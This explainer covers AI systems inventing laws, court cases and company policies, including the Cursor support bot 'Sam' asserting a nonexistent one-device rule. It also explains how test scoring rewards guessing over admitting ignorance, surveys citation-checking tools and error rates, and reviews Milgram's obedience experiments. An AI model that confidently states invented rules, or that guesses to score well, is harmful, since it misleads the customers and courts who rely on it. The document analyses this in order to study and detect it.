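# Invented laws, policies and official directives in AI output, and why people defer to them

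## What it means for an AI to invent an official rule

AI systems sometimes cite a law, court ruling, company policy or official order that does not exist. Lawyers have submitted these inventions to courts, and customers have made decisions because of them. The subject involves the engineering of language models, the psychology of obedience and the philosophy of law. Few experiments test invented rules directly, so much of what researchers can say about people's reactions comes from related research. A well-documented case from April 2025 involves Cursor, an AI coding assistant sold by the startup Anysphere.

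### The Cursor support bot

Programmers who used Cursor on more than one machine were logged out when they switched between them. One of them, a Reddit user called BrokenToasterOven, asked customer support why. A chatbot called "Sam" replied by email, citing a policy that Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, did not have. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) quotes Sam's claim that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

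The user posted the exchange, and other customers called the rule "asinine" and "terrible". One, who ran ten machines at once, refused to pay for ten subscriptions and said they were cancelling. About three hours later, Michael Truell, Anysphere's co-founder and chief executive, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and apologised for the confusion. Anysphere had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was checking whether that change caused the logouts. eWeek later reported that it had, and that the company refunded affected users and began to label support replies written by AI.

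The number of customers who left is unknown. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that the bot announced the rule to several customers and that some of them cancelled. eWeek mentions only threats to cancel.

The one-device rule is an example of *invented authority*, which is a law, ruling, policy or official directive that an AI output presents as real but that does not exist or is not as the output describes it. An *authority cue* is a feature that signals official backing, such as an agency's name, a section number, a case citation or bureaucratic wording. In Sam's email, the cues were the company's support desk as the sender and "core security feature" as the reason for the rule. *Deference* means accepting or acting on a claim because of who is said to stand behind it, without weighing its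 content. The people whose complaints Fisher quotes were angry, but they still seem to have deferred, since they attacked the rule's merits without questioning whether it existed.

Still, the case is weaker evidence of deference than it first appears. A support desk is normally a good source on its own company's policy. The logouts were also real, so customers may have believed the rule partly because it explained something they had seen themselves.

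Deference is distinct from reliance, skepticism and verification. *Reliance* means letting an answer affect a decision, as the customers who cancelled did. *Skepticism* means recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. *Verification* means checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Skepticism may not lead to verification, and a customer who trusts an answer may still check it out of habit.

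### Why a language model writes rules that do not exist

Researchers classify the Cursor reply as a *hallucination*, meaning plausible AI output that is false or unsupported, produced without anyone intending to deceive. Part of the explanation is that a language model composes an answer by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next, which developers train it to do on a very large body of text. This process doesn't include looking up the law. Figueroa's *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) contrasts language models with search engines, which retrieve information rather than produce it. Many developers add a retrieval step, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that grounding answers in documents has made them more accurate, though still short of 100%.

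Prediction works well for whatever recurs in the training text and badly for what appears once or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a version of this that holds even when the training text contains no errors. Their proof turns the model into a judge of validity, in the sense of a yes/no classifier: it counts a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then bound the rate of false output by the classifier's rate of mistakes:

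$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err<sub>iiv</sub> ("is it valid?") is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid sentences and random plausible errors. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data, which is usually small after this first stage of training. Where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, a model that cannot tell them apart will produce wrong ones at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, and if 20% of those in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those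 appear over and over.

Official language combines predictable wording with arbitrary facts, often in a single sentence. A made-up example is "Under section 14(3) of the Rented Dwellings Act, a landlord must give 28 days' written notice." The "under section", the bracketed subsection and the "must" recur across thousands of statutes, so a model can learn them much as it learns grammar. Whether section 14(3) exists, and whether the period is 28 days or 21, is closer to a person's birthday, an arbitrary fact that can't be worked out from patterns. A model can therefore get the fact wrong while getting the form right, and the form is most of what makes the sentence look official. This is an inference from the result of Kalai and colleagues, who did not study legal text. If it is right, models should invent more about obscure bylaws than about famous constitutional articles, which counts of invented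 citations can test.

Scoring also encourages models to guess. After the first stage of training, developers train the model further and choose between versions partly by their results on standard tests, which mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has one chance in ten of naming the correct section of an act. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess may score and a blank cannot. An earlier version of the research, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual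 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked slightly above GPT-5-mini for accuracy, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors.

The proposed fix is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so the guess at a section number, with its one-in-ten chance of being right, now has an expected score of 0.1 − (0.9 × 9) = −8.

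A model often has some internal sign that it is guessing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small open models just before each wrote its first word. It compared the score of the likeliest word that would begin an answer with the score of the likeliest word that would begin an admission of ignorance. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41% across models. Components in the earlier layers of the network increased the tendency to answer, and later components reduced it, often by too little. The test questions came from general-knowledge and reading-comprehension sets that did not focus on law, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence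 of how often a leading commercial model invents a statute.

This explanation is only an inference when applied to Cursor. The company was still investigating the logouts when it replied on Reddit, so the bot probably had no document that gave the true cause. Device limits are common in software subscriptions, so "one device per subscription" was a likely phrase in a reply to that complaint. Nobody outside the company can check this against the system itself, and the AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1039*, lists the developer of the underlying model as unknown.

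People who study hallucination disagree about whether it can ever stop. Amr Awadallah, chief executive of the AI company Vectara, told the New York Times that models "will always hallucinate". Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound covers only models fresh from the first stage of training. Hallucination is avoidable in principle, since a program that answered from a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but few people would want such a program. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can therefore lower the rate of invention, but one drawback is that the model answers fewer questions.

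### Five types

Invented authority takes at least five forms. The second, third and fourth examples are hypothetical.

1. **A rule that does not exist.** ChatGPT made up court decisions that lawyers then cited in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*.
2. **A real source with false content.** A chatbot cites a genuine section of a tax code for a deduction that the section does not contain.
3. **A repealed rule.** A chatbot tells a traveller to file an entry form that the government abolished last year.
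4. **A rule from another jurisdiction.** A tenant in Glasgow asks about eviction and receives the notice period for England.
5. **An organisation's own policy, misstated by its own chatbot.** Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved traveller that he could claim a reduced fare after buying full-price tickets.

The types overlap, and Cursor's rule belongs to both the first and the last. Repealed and foreign rules count because the output wrongly presents them as binding on the reader. They probably also arise differently from the other types. A model can reproduce a repealed rule word for word from old text and have good statistical reason to be confident in it, so training the model to admit uncertainty may not help much. A reader who searches for the rule will also find it and may stop looking.

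### Authority over belief and authority over conduct

Philosophers distinguish epistemic authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor who tells a patient that a mole is harmless is exercising epistemic authority. Legal authority is practical, so a health officer who orders a restaurant to close gives the owner a reason to close it, whether or not the owner agrees that the kitchen is dirty.

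The standard account of practical authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) summarizes it as the view that an authority issues directives and claims to be justified in demanding that people treat them as "protected reasons" for action. A protected reason combines a reason to do something with a further reason to set aside the considerations against doing it. A no-parking sign gives a driver a reason to move the car and a reason to disregard the rain, the empty street and the shortness of the errand.

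An invented law makes both kinds of claim. The reader has to believe that a body with the power to make the rule did so, and then has to obey it without reconsidering whether it is a good rule. The duty to obey depends entirely on the rule having been made. If no legislature passed section 14(3), the landlord has no duty under it, however sensible 28 days' notice may be.

Cursor's customers believed the invented one-device rule, but those whose posts reporters quoted complained or left instead of working on one machine. Anyone who measures only compliance would count them as unaffected, even though they lost a product they wanted because of a false belief.

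Raz's account also suggests why good judgement protects people less well against invented rules than against other false claims. On his view, people must be able to identify a directive and its content without weighing the reasons for and against it. A rule is a rule because of its source. People may doubt a medical claim because it is absurd, but real rules are often absurd too, so a customer who finds a policy "asinine" has learned almost nothing about whether it exists. This is an inference from the philosophy, and no experiment on Cursor's customers supports it. If it is right, the useful check is on the rule's source, and deferring to a rule whose source checks out is ordinary law-abiding behaviour.

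A rule is not invented merely because an AI wrote it. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that the city council had adopted an act written entirely by ChatGPT from his 49-word prompt. Rabanos and Spaić use the episode to argue that law can come from a text drafted without intention. The Porto Alegre text differed from Sam's email because a body with the power to make the rule had adopted it.

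### Accident and impersonation

A fraudster who emails a forged tax demand also presents an obligation that does not exist, and may well have a chatbot write the letter. This differs from an AI inventing a rule because the fraudster knows the demand is false and wants to deceive. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, similarly separates hallucination from disinformation because disinformation is an intentional falsehood, while a model has neither beliefs nor an aim to mislead. The AI Incident Database classifies the Cursor case as unintentional misinformation, although a machine assigned that label. The label fits the facts, since Anysphere gained nothing from the rule and lost customers over it.

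Even if nobody decided on the rule, somebody chose to put a human name on the support email, which is a cue of authority. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised the company for failing to tell users that Sam was a bot.

Readers can find an accidentally invented rule harder to spot than a fraudulent one. People learn to look for signs of fraud such as a strange sender, a demand for urgent payment or an account number that does not match. An accidental invention may have none of these. Sam's email, for example, came from the real company in answer to a real question. Shao notes that experiments are still needed to determine whether the official tone of such text makes it more persuasive.

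Someone can repeat an invented rule by mistake at first and later use the same words to deceive. A landlord who believes a chatbot's invented notice period and copies it into a letter is passing on a mistake. If the tenant's adviser then shows the landlord that the rule does not exist and the landlord sends the letter again, the landlord is deceiving the tenant.

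## Checking whether a cited rule exists, and counting how often models invent one

Anyone who doubts a rule in an AI answer has to trace it to the body that supposedly made it. They need to isolate the claim, find the official register or database, and confirm that the source exists. Then they need to read the passage and check that it supports the claim, is in force and applies to the case at hand. Invented rules fail at different steps, and a quick search fails to expose many of them.

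### How to check a rule

A single official-sounding sentence usually holds several claims, so the first step is to separate them. The made-up rule from the Rented Dwellings Act implies that an act of that name exists, that it has a section 14(3), that the section sets a notice period of 28 days, that it is in force, and that it covers the reader's tenancy. Any one of these can be false while the rest are true. An American case citation contains even more claims. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, break down the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". It gives, in order, the parties' names, the volume, series and opening page of the printed law report, the page that supports the point, the court, and the year. All of these have to match. If an AI writes only that "regulations require" something, the reader can ask for a source, but has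 nothing to check until the AI names one.

Next the reader needs the register or database where the rule would appear if it were real. For a statute, this is usually the government's statute book, which many countries put online for free. Going there directly is safer than following a link in the AI's answer, because models invent links too.

The United States has no single free register of case law. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 per query. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, has gaps and doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. Checking is easier in Canada, where the law societies maintain CanLII, a free database with nearly every judgment since 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII".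 But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII bars automated access, so free checking software can't use it.

Asking a chatbot whether its own citation is real does not replace checking a register. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time often failed to detect their own errors about cases. They also often answered as if a false legal assumption in the user's question were true, so a leading question ("what does section 14(3) say about pets?") may produce a second invention that appears to confirm the first.

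Confirming that a source exists takes two searches, one for the name and one for the number. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The volume and page are real, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who searched only for the number would find a case and might stop checking. Together, the two searches catch rules and cases that were made up outright. A failed search does not prove that a rule was invented, because the database may have a gap. The reader should also try a second database, look at older versions of the statute, and check whether the section number is higher than that of the statute's last section.

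Reading the cited passage catches citations that attribute false content to a real source. Such citations are common in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, and that in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, for instance, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation claimant must prove. *Blackwell* exists, at the volume and page the lawyer gave, but it contains no such rule.

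The last step is to confirm that the passage supports the claim, is in force and applies to the reader's situation. Only this step catches the abolished entry form, or the English notice period that a chatbot gives a tenant in Glasgow, because in both cases the law is or was real and its text matches the answer. The reader needs to know when the provision took effect, when it ended if it is no longer in force, and which places and people it covers. The 28-day period, for example, may be real but apply to a different kind of tenancy.

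Company policies and unpublished official guidance are the hardest for an outsider to check, because there is no public register to search. The organisation holds the only authoritative copy and can change it without telling anyone. A policy missing from the website may still be real, since many policies are internal. Customers normally ask the support desk about a policy, but the support desk may be the same chatbot that invented it. Cursor's customers got a clear answer only because the chief executive stepped in. Most people will have to ask a human employee for the written policy, with its title and date, and compare it with the contract they agreed to. Freedom-of-information laws can force some public bodies to release guidance, though often too slowly to help with the decision.

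### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues tested how much of this work software can do. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of what a court had decided, which language models had written for Dahl's study, and the team checked these by hand. The full set contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. Each checker had to pick out the false passages in a test portion of 390 items. Most checkers ran as agents that could search CourtListener and the web, open court opinions and keep notes, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt.

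*Recall* is the share of planted errors that the checker finds, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. GPT-5 reached 84.4% recall with search tools and 58.2% without them, a gap that matters for any grader that can't look things up. Its precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, had higher precision (76.1%) but lower recall (62.8%). Its F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high, was the best at 68.8%.

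Recall varied widely with the kind of error:

| Planted error | What the checker needs | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation to nothing | Database lookup | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and number from different cases | Database lookup | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Opinion with official page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | Text of the opinion | 95.2% | 71.7% |
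| False account of the decision | Text of the opinion | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score in the first row probably overstates GPT-5's ability. Liu and colleagues made their non-existent citations by naming law report series that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which a model may recognise as wrong without looking anything up. An invented case placed in a real series would be a harder test. The low scores for page numbers are due more to access than ability, since free databases often lack the official pagination.

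Many false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test set included 132 genuine citations with no match in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. Weaker models seem to have treated a failed lookup as proof that a citation was invented, while stronger ones looked elsewhere. The GPT-5 agent also ran out of steps on 29.5% of excerpts, although the median excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the team collected had more than a thousand. Some apparent false alarms were correct. The agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made years earlier, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

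Precision depends heavily on how common invented citations are in the document. The following numbers are illustrative. A brief has 40 citations, of which 2 are invented, and a checker catches 90% of invented citations and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. On average it raises 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct flags and 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false ones, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{1.8}{1.8 + 1.9} \approx 0.49$$

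About half of the flags are wrong, even though the checker correctly passes 95% of the real citations. If 10 of the 40 citations were invented, the same checker would raise 9 correct flags and 1.5 false ones on average, so 86% of its flags would be right. About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' test set contain an error, which is probably far more than in most filings, so precision in everyday use is likely to be lower than they report.

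A citation that the checker passes is much less likely to be invented than one it flags. In the example with 2 inventions, about 36 citations go unflagged, and on average 0.2 of them are invented, or roughly one in 180. But if the checker's misses are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two inventions goes unflagged, so a lawyer who faces a penalty for a single fake case can't rely on the checker alone. The checker also flags some real citations, and a court clerk who treats every flag as proof will wrongly accuse the people who cited them.

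### Whether the source supports the claim

After finding the right document, a checker still has to determine what it supports. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested this step separately by giving seven models the full text of a court decision and having them sort claims about it as supported, contradicted or not in the decision. The test used 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 one-line claims, written like the summaries that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half, and did not contain what the remaining quarter described.

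The best model was right 97% of the time and the worst 81%. Across all seven, the models marked 4.3% of contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of claims that were absent from the text. This is probably because a model can detect a contradiction by finding one sentence, but has to check the whole text to confirm that a claim is absent. The models did worst on claims that the decision had relied on an earlier case it never mentioned, averaging 72% correct, with Llama 3.3 at 24% and Gemini 3 Flash at 95%. This is a problem for checking invented authority, because usually the source contains nothing on the point.

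Some of the 15.4% are errors only under the strict rules of the test. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision never used those words, but it cited the section of New York's traffic law that creates that offence. Models that marked the claim as supported were right about the law but broke the instruction to use only the text. This would not mislead a reader who wants to know whether a law is real, but it would mislead a lawyer who must show that the decision contains those words. The claims are also mostly synthetic. Demir and Canbaz modelled them on human-written examples that they collected using Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, which may have given that model an advantage.

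The models tended to make different mistakes. On 290 claims, three or more of the seven models were wrong, but all seven were wrong on only 8, so a second model from another company can catch much of what the first one misses.

Links are the easiest thing to check automatically. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tried to open the links that ten commercial models and research agents gave as references. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, they counted the link as invented, although the archive has gaps. Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of links failed, and between 3% and 13% appeared never to have existed. For four of OpenAI's search models, every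 failed link was counted as invented.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that ran these tests and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. Failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify between a tenth and a fifth of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Even a perfect result would show only that the linked pages exist, so a chatbot with this tool could still cite a real government page for a rule that the page doesn't contain, and the working link would make the rule look more official.

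### How often models invent law

The best-known error rates come from two studies, and companies have since replaced the models behind both. Dahl and colleagues asked four models questions about randomly chosen federal cases, from whether a case existed to whether two cases agreed. Error rates ranged from 58% (ChatGPT 4) to 88% (Llama 2). Many of the wrong answers invented no law, since naming the wrong court or judge also counted. The models did better on prominent cases and courts, as Kalai and colleagues' work would predict. In a 2025 article, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools, some of which their makers advertised as free of hallucinations. These tools look up documents before answering, but they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

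To measure change over time, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models, each the default for free users when it was current. They based the requests on real filings found to contain invented citations, and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results against CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial database. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%, and the increase is larger than chance would explain. These figures are minimums, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as invented only if the case did not exist or its name and number did not match, so they did not count real cases cited for made-up rulings.

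If each of 15 citations in a document has the same independent chance of being invented, about 17% of such documents would contain at least one fake at a rate of 1.23% per citation, and about 64% would at 6.57%. The newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. The test is good evidence against the idea that each new model invents less than the last, but it covers only one company's free models and stops a year before the strongest models of late 2026.

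Other recent work measures something close to invention, whether a model declines to answer when it has no good answer to give. Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, but the summary of that case's holding (what the court decided) has been removed, and the model must pick the missing summary from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer for 1,670 of the passages by replacing the correct summary with a similar one from another case.

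The six chatbot-style models usually picked a holding anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 37.8% of the passages without a correct answer, GPT-6 Luna in 67.1%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81.1% and GPT-4o-mini in 85.6%. Choosing at random among the six options would mean picking a holding 83% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini was slightly worse than chance at detecting that the answer was missing. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the wrong options were real holdings from real cases. The figures therefore show how readily a cheap model attaches the wrong content to a real source when given similar options. They are weaker evidence about whether a flagship model would make up a statute.

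Demir also tested four "decision models", a type of model launched in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30.1% of the passages without a correct answer, but it also made no choice in 26.2% of those with one. Demir got better results by accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a decision model agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a human even though the correct holding was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

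Whether that exchange is worth making depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unneeded review. Demir scores each arrangement as

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{unneeded reviews}$$

where k is the number of unneeded reviews that would do as much harm as one wrong citation. If k is 1, a decision model on its own is nearly as good as anything else. If k is 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research. It is surely higher for a court filing than for a student's first draft.

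The figures for the strongest models come from a general test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in six fields, one of which is law, and allows a model to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

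In late 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for the previous model. These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they are not the share of all answers that are wrong. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 11% on the other 40 means about 4 wrong answers, and a rate of 51% means about 20.

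The spread suggests that how often a model guesses depends a lot on how the company trains it, as Kalai and colleagues' account of scoring would predict. It also means that readers can't assume leading chatbots are equally likely to make up an answer. But none of these tests measures how often the flagship models of late 2026 invent a statute, and the rate for law may be very different from the overall rates.

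### Rates that measure the database

To count invented citations automatically, a program looks each one up in a database, so a real citation that is missing from the database gets counted as invented. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models and checked every article of law cited in the 400 answers against an index of the articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. With an early version of the index, which held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations counted as hallucinations. With a later version, which held 331 million records, the rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%.

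The small index was missing whole chapters of law. Another system answered a question about customs offences by citing articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which cover those offences. The index had none of these articles, so the system scored zero. Ovcharov looked up all 54 distinct citations that the small index had flagged for that system, and every one was a real article.

A simple model explains what goes missing. If an index keeps each record of a citation with probability p, and courts have cited an article k times, then the chance that the article appears in the index at all is

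$$1 - (1 - p)^{k}$$

The small index had about one record for every 700 in the large one. At that rate, an article that courts have cited 5,000 times is almost certain to appear in the small index, while one cited 100 times has about a 13% chance. A model that cites real but obscure law will therefore appear to be inventing it. This calculation, which used no information about the models' quality, reproduced the small index's scores to within about two percentage points. The ranking of the four models also changed between the two indexes, but with only 100 questions, the differences between models were too small to be meaningful in either.

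The large index flagged four articles. Two had numbers beyond the end of their codes, such as article 393 of a Housing Code that stops at 193, and were clearly invented. One was real, but no court in the index had cited it. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, article 261 of the Labour Code, which looks like a repealed provision but might instead be missing from the legislation registry. A failed lookup can't by itself show whether an article was invented, repealed or left out of the database.

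The very low rate on the large index also measures only whether the cited article exists. The Housing Code has 189 numbered articles up to number 193, so a number picked at random from that range would match a real article about 98% of the time. For statutes with continuous numbering, an existence check will miss nearly all wrong citations, and the reader has to open the article to catch them.

American data has the same problem on a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from appeal briefs that lawyers wrote before ChatGPT, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them. A researcher who treated every failed lookup as an invention would conclude that human lawyers made up 10% of the cases they cited. Liu and colleagues avoided this error in their ChatGPT counts by also checking Westlaw. Comparing two published rates therefore requires knowing which database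 each study used and how it counted citations that weren't there.

### Fake cases inside legal databases

Databases can also err by containing things that don't exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how this began. On 22 June 2023 Judge Castel published his ruling on the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and attached a copy of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the cases ChatGPT had invented, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases in the United States, imported the ruling and the full text of the fake case. They also turned the citations inside it into links, which led to more fake cases. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image of it and added disclaimers.

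Lexis and Westlaw now both put a warning above opinions that discuss suspect citations. By 5 June 2026 Lexis had warnings on 889 opinions and Westlaw on 797, so at least 92 opinions with a warning on Lexis had none on Westlaw. Both companies have also sometimes linked a fake case to the real one with the same volume and page number. A reader who clicks on such a link reaches a genuine decision and will notice the problem only by comparing the names. Lexis is trying to prevent this by blocking links from suspect citations.

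When judges quote fake cases, later checks become harder because a search for the name now returns a real court document. This could mislead software too. When Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College* in CourtListener, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case and concluded that the case was real. The conclusion was correct, and the method is good practice for an obscure decision. But the same reasoning would accept the fake case *Varghese*, which also appears in a federal court document, unless the agent read enough of the ruling to see why it was mentioned. An index like Ovcharov's, which collects citations from court decisions by their format, could similarly record a made-up article that a judge had quoted to condemn it. Neither group tested this, so the size of the risk is unknown.

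Warnings help only if software and readers can recognise them. The librarian who wrote the UNC account had set up an alert for Westlaw's warning, but the alert stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording. A warning also depends on someone spotting the fake. Demir notes that the documented cases now include judges' own orders, and an invented case that a judge relied on without noticing would look like any other precedent until someone tried to read it.

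The fake case, *Varghese*, has spread very little so far. By June 2026, other courts had cited the *Mata* ruling more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in an opinion disciplining a lawyer.

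## Predicting compliance from research on obedience and authority

Checking whether a rule is real protects only the people who think to check. Psychologists have studied when people obey someone who seems to be in charge since the early 1960s, and their experiments are the usual starting point for predicting how people will respond to an official-sounding rule. The classic experiments didn't involve invented laws or chatbots. A 2021 field experiment in the Chicago area is the closest match, because the caller claimed to represent a US government agency that did not exist.

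### Milgram's shock experiments

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man drew lots with an actor posing as a second volunteer, and the rigged draw always made the participant the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The learner sat strapped into a chair in the next room. Whenever he gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to give him what seemed to be an electric shock by pressing the next of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no real shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent.

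If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a grey technician's coat used up to four prompts in a fixed order. They were "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", a statement that it was essential to continue, and "You have no other choice, you must go on." He had no power to enforce any of this, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50* notes, and the men could keep their $4.50 whatever they did. Even so, 26 of the 40 went all the way to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the set-up had predicted, on average, that 1.2% would reach 450 volts. Many of the men who obeyed sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter.

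Most people remember the 65% figure, but Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed. Rates for individual versions ranged from 2.5% to 92.5%.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner cries out from the next room (baseline) | 25 of 40 |
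| Experimenter leaves, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |

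Judging by Milgram's obedience experiments, an impressive agency name may matter less than people assume. Obedience fell when Milgram moved from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city, where 19 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, and textbook writers often cite this as evidence that prestigious institutions command more obedience. But Milgram had run the same script at Yale with two different pairs of actors, and 26 of 40 obeyed one pair while 20 of 40 obeyed the other, so changing the actors made about as much difference as leaving Yale. When Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions of the experiment together, the setting had no significant effect, while the experimenter's distance and disagreement between experimenters both did. However, the Bridgeport participants still had a researcher in the room telling them what to do.

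Critics have attacked both the ethics and the quality of these experiments. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) criticises Milgram for deceiving and distressing participants. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts, so some participants gave in to improvised arguments. Milgram reported in 1963 that nobody had suspected the machine was fake, but his own notes suggest that people found some versions of the experiment hard to take seriously. A participant who doubts the shocks are real can press every switch without believing that he is hurting anyone, so counting him as obedient inflates the obedience rate.

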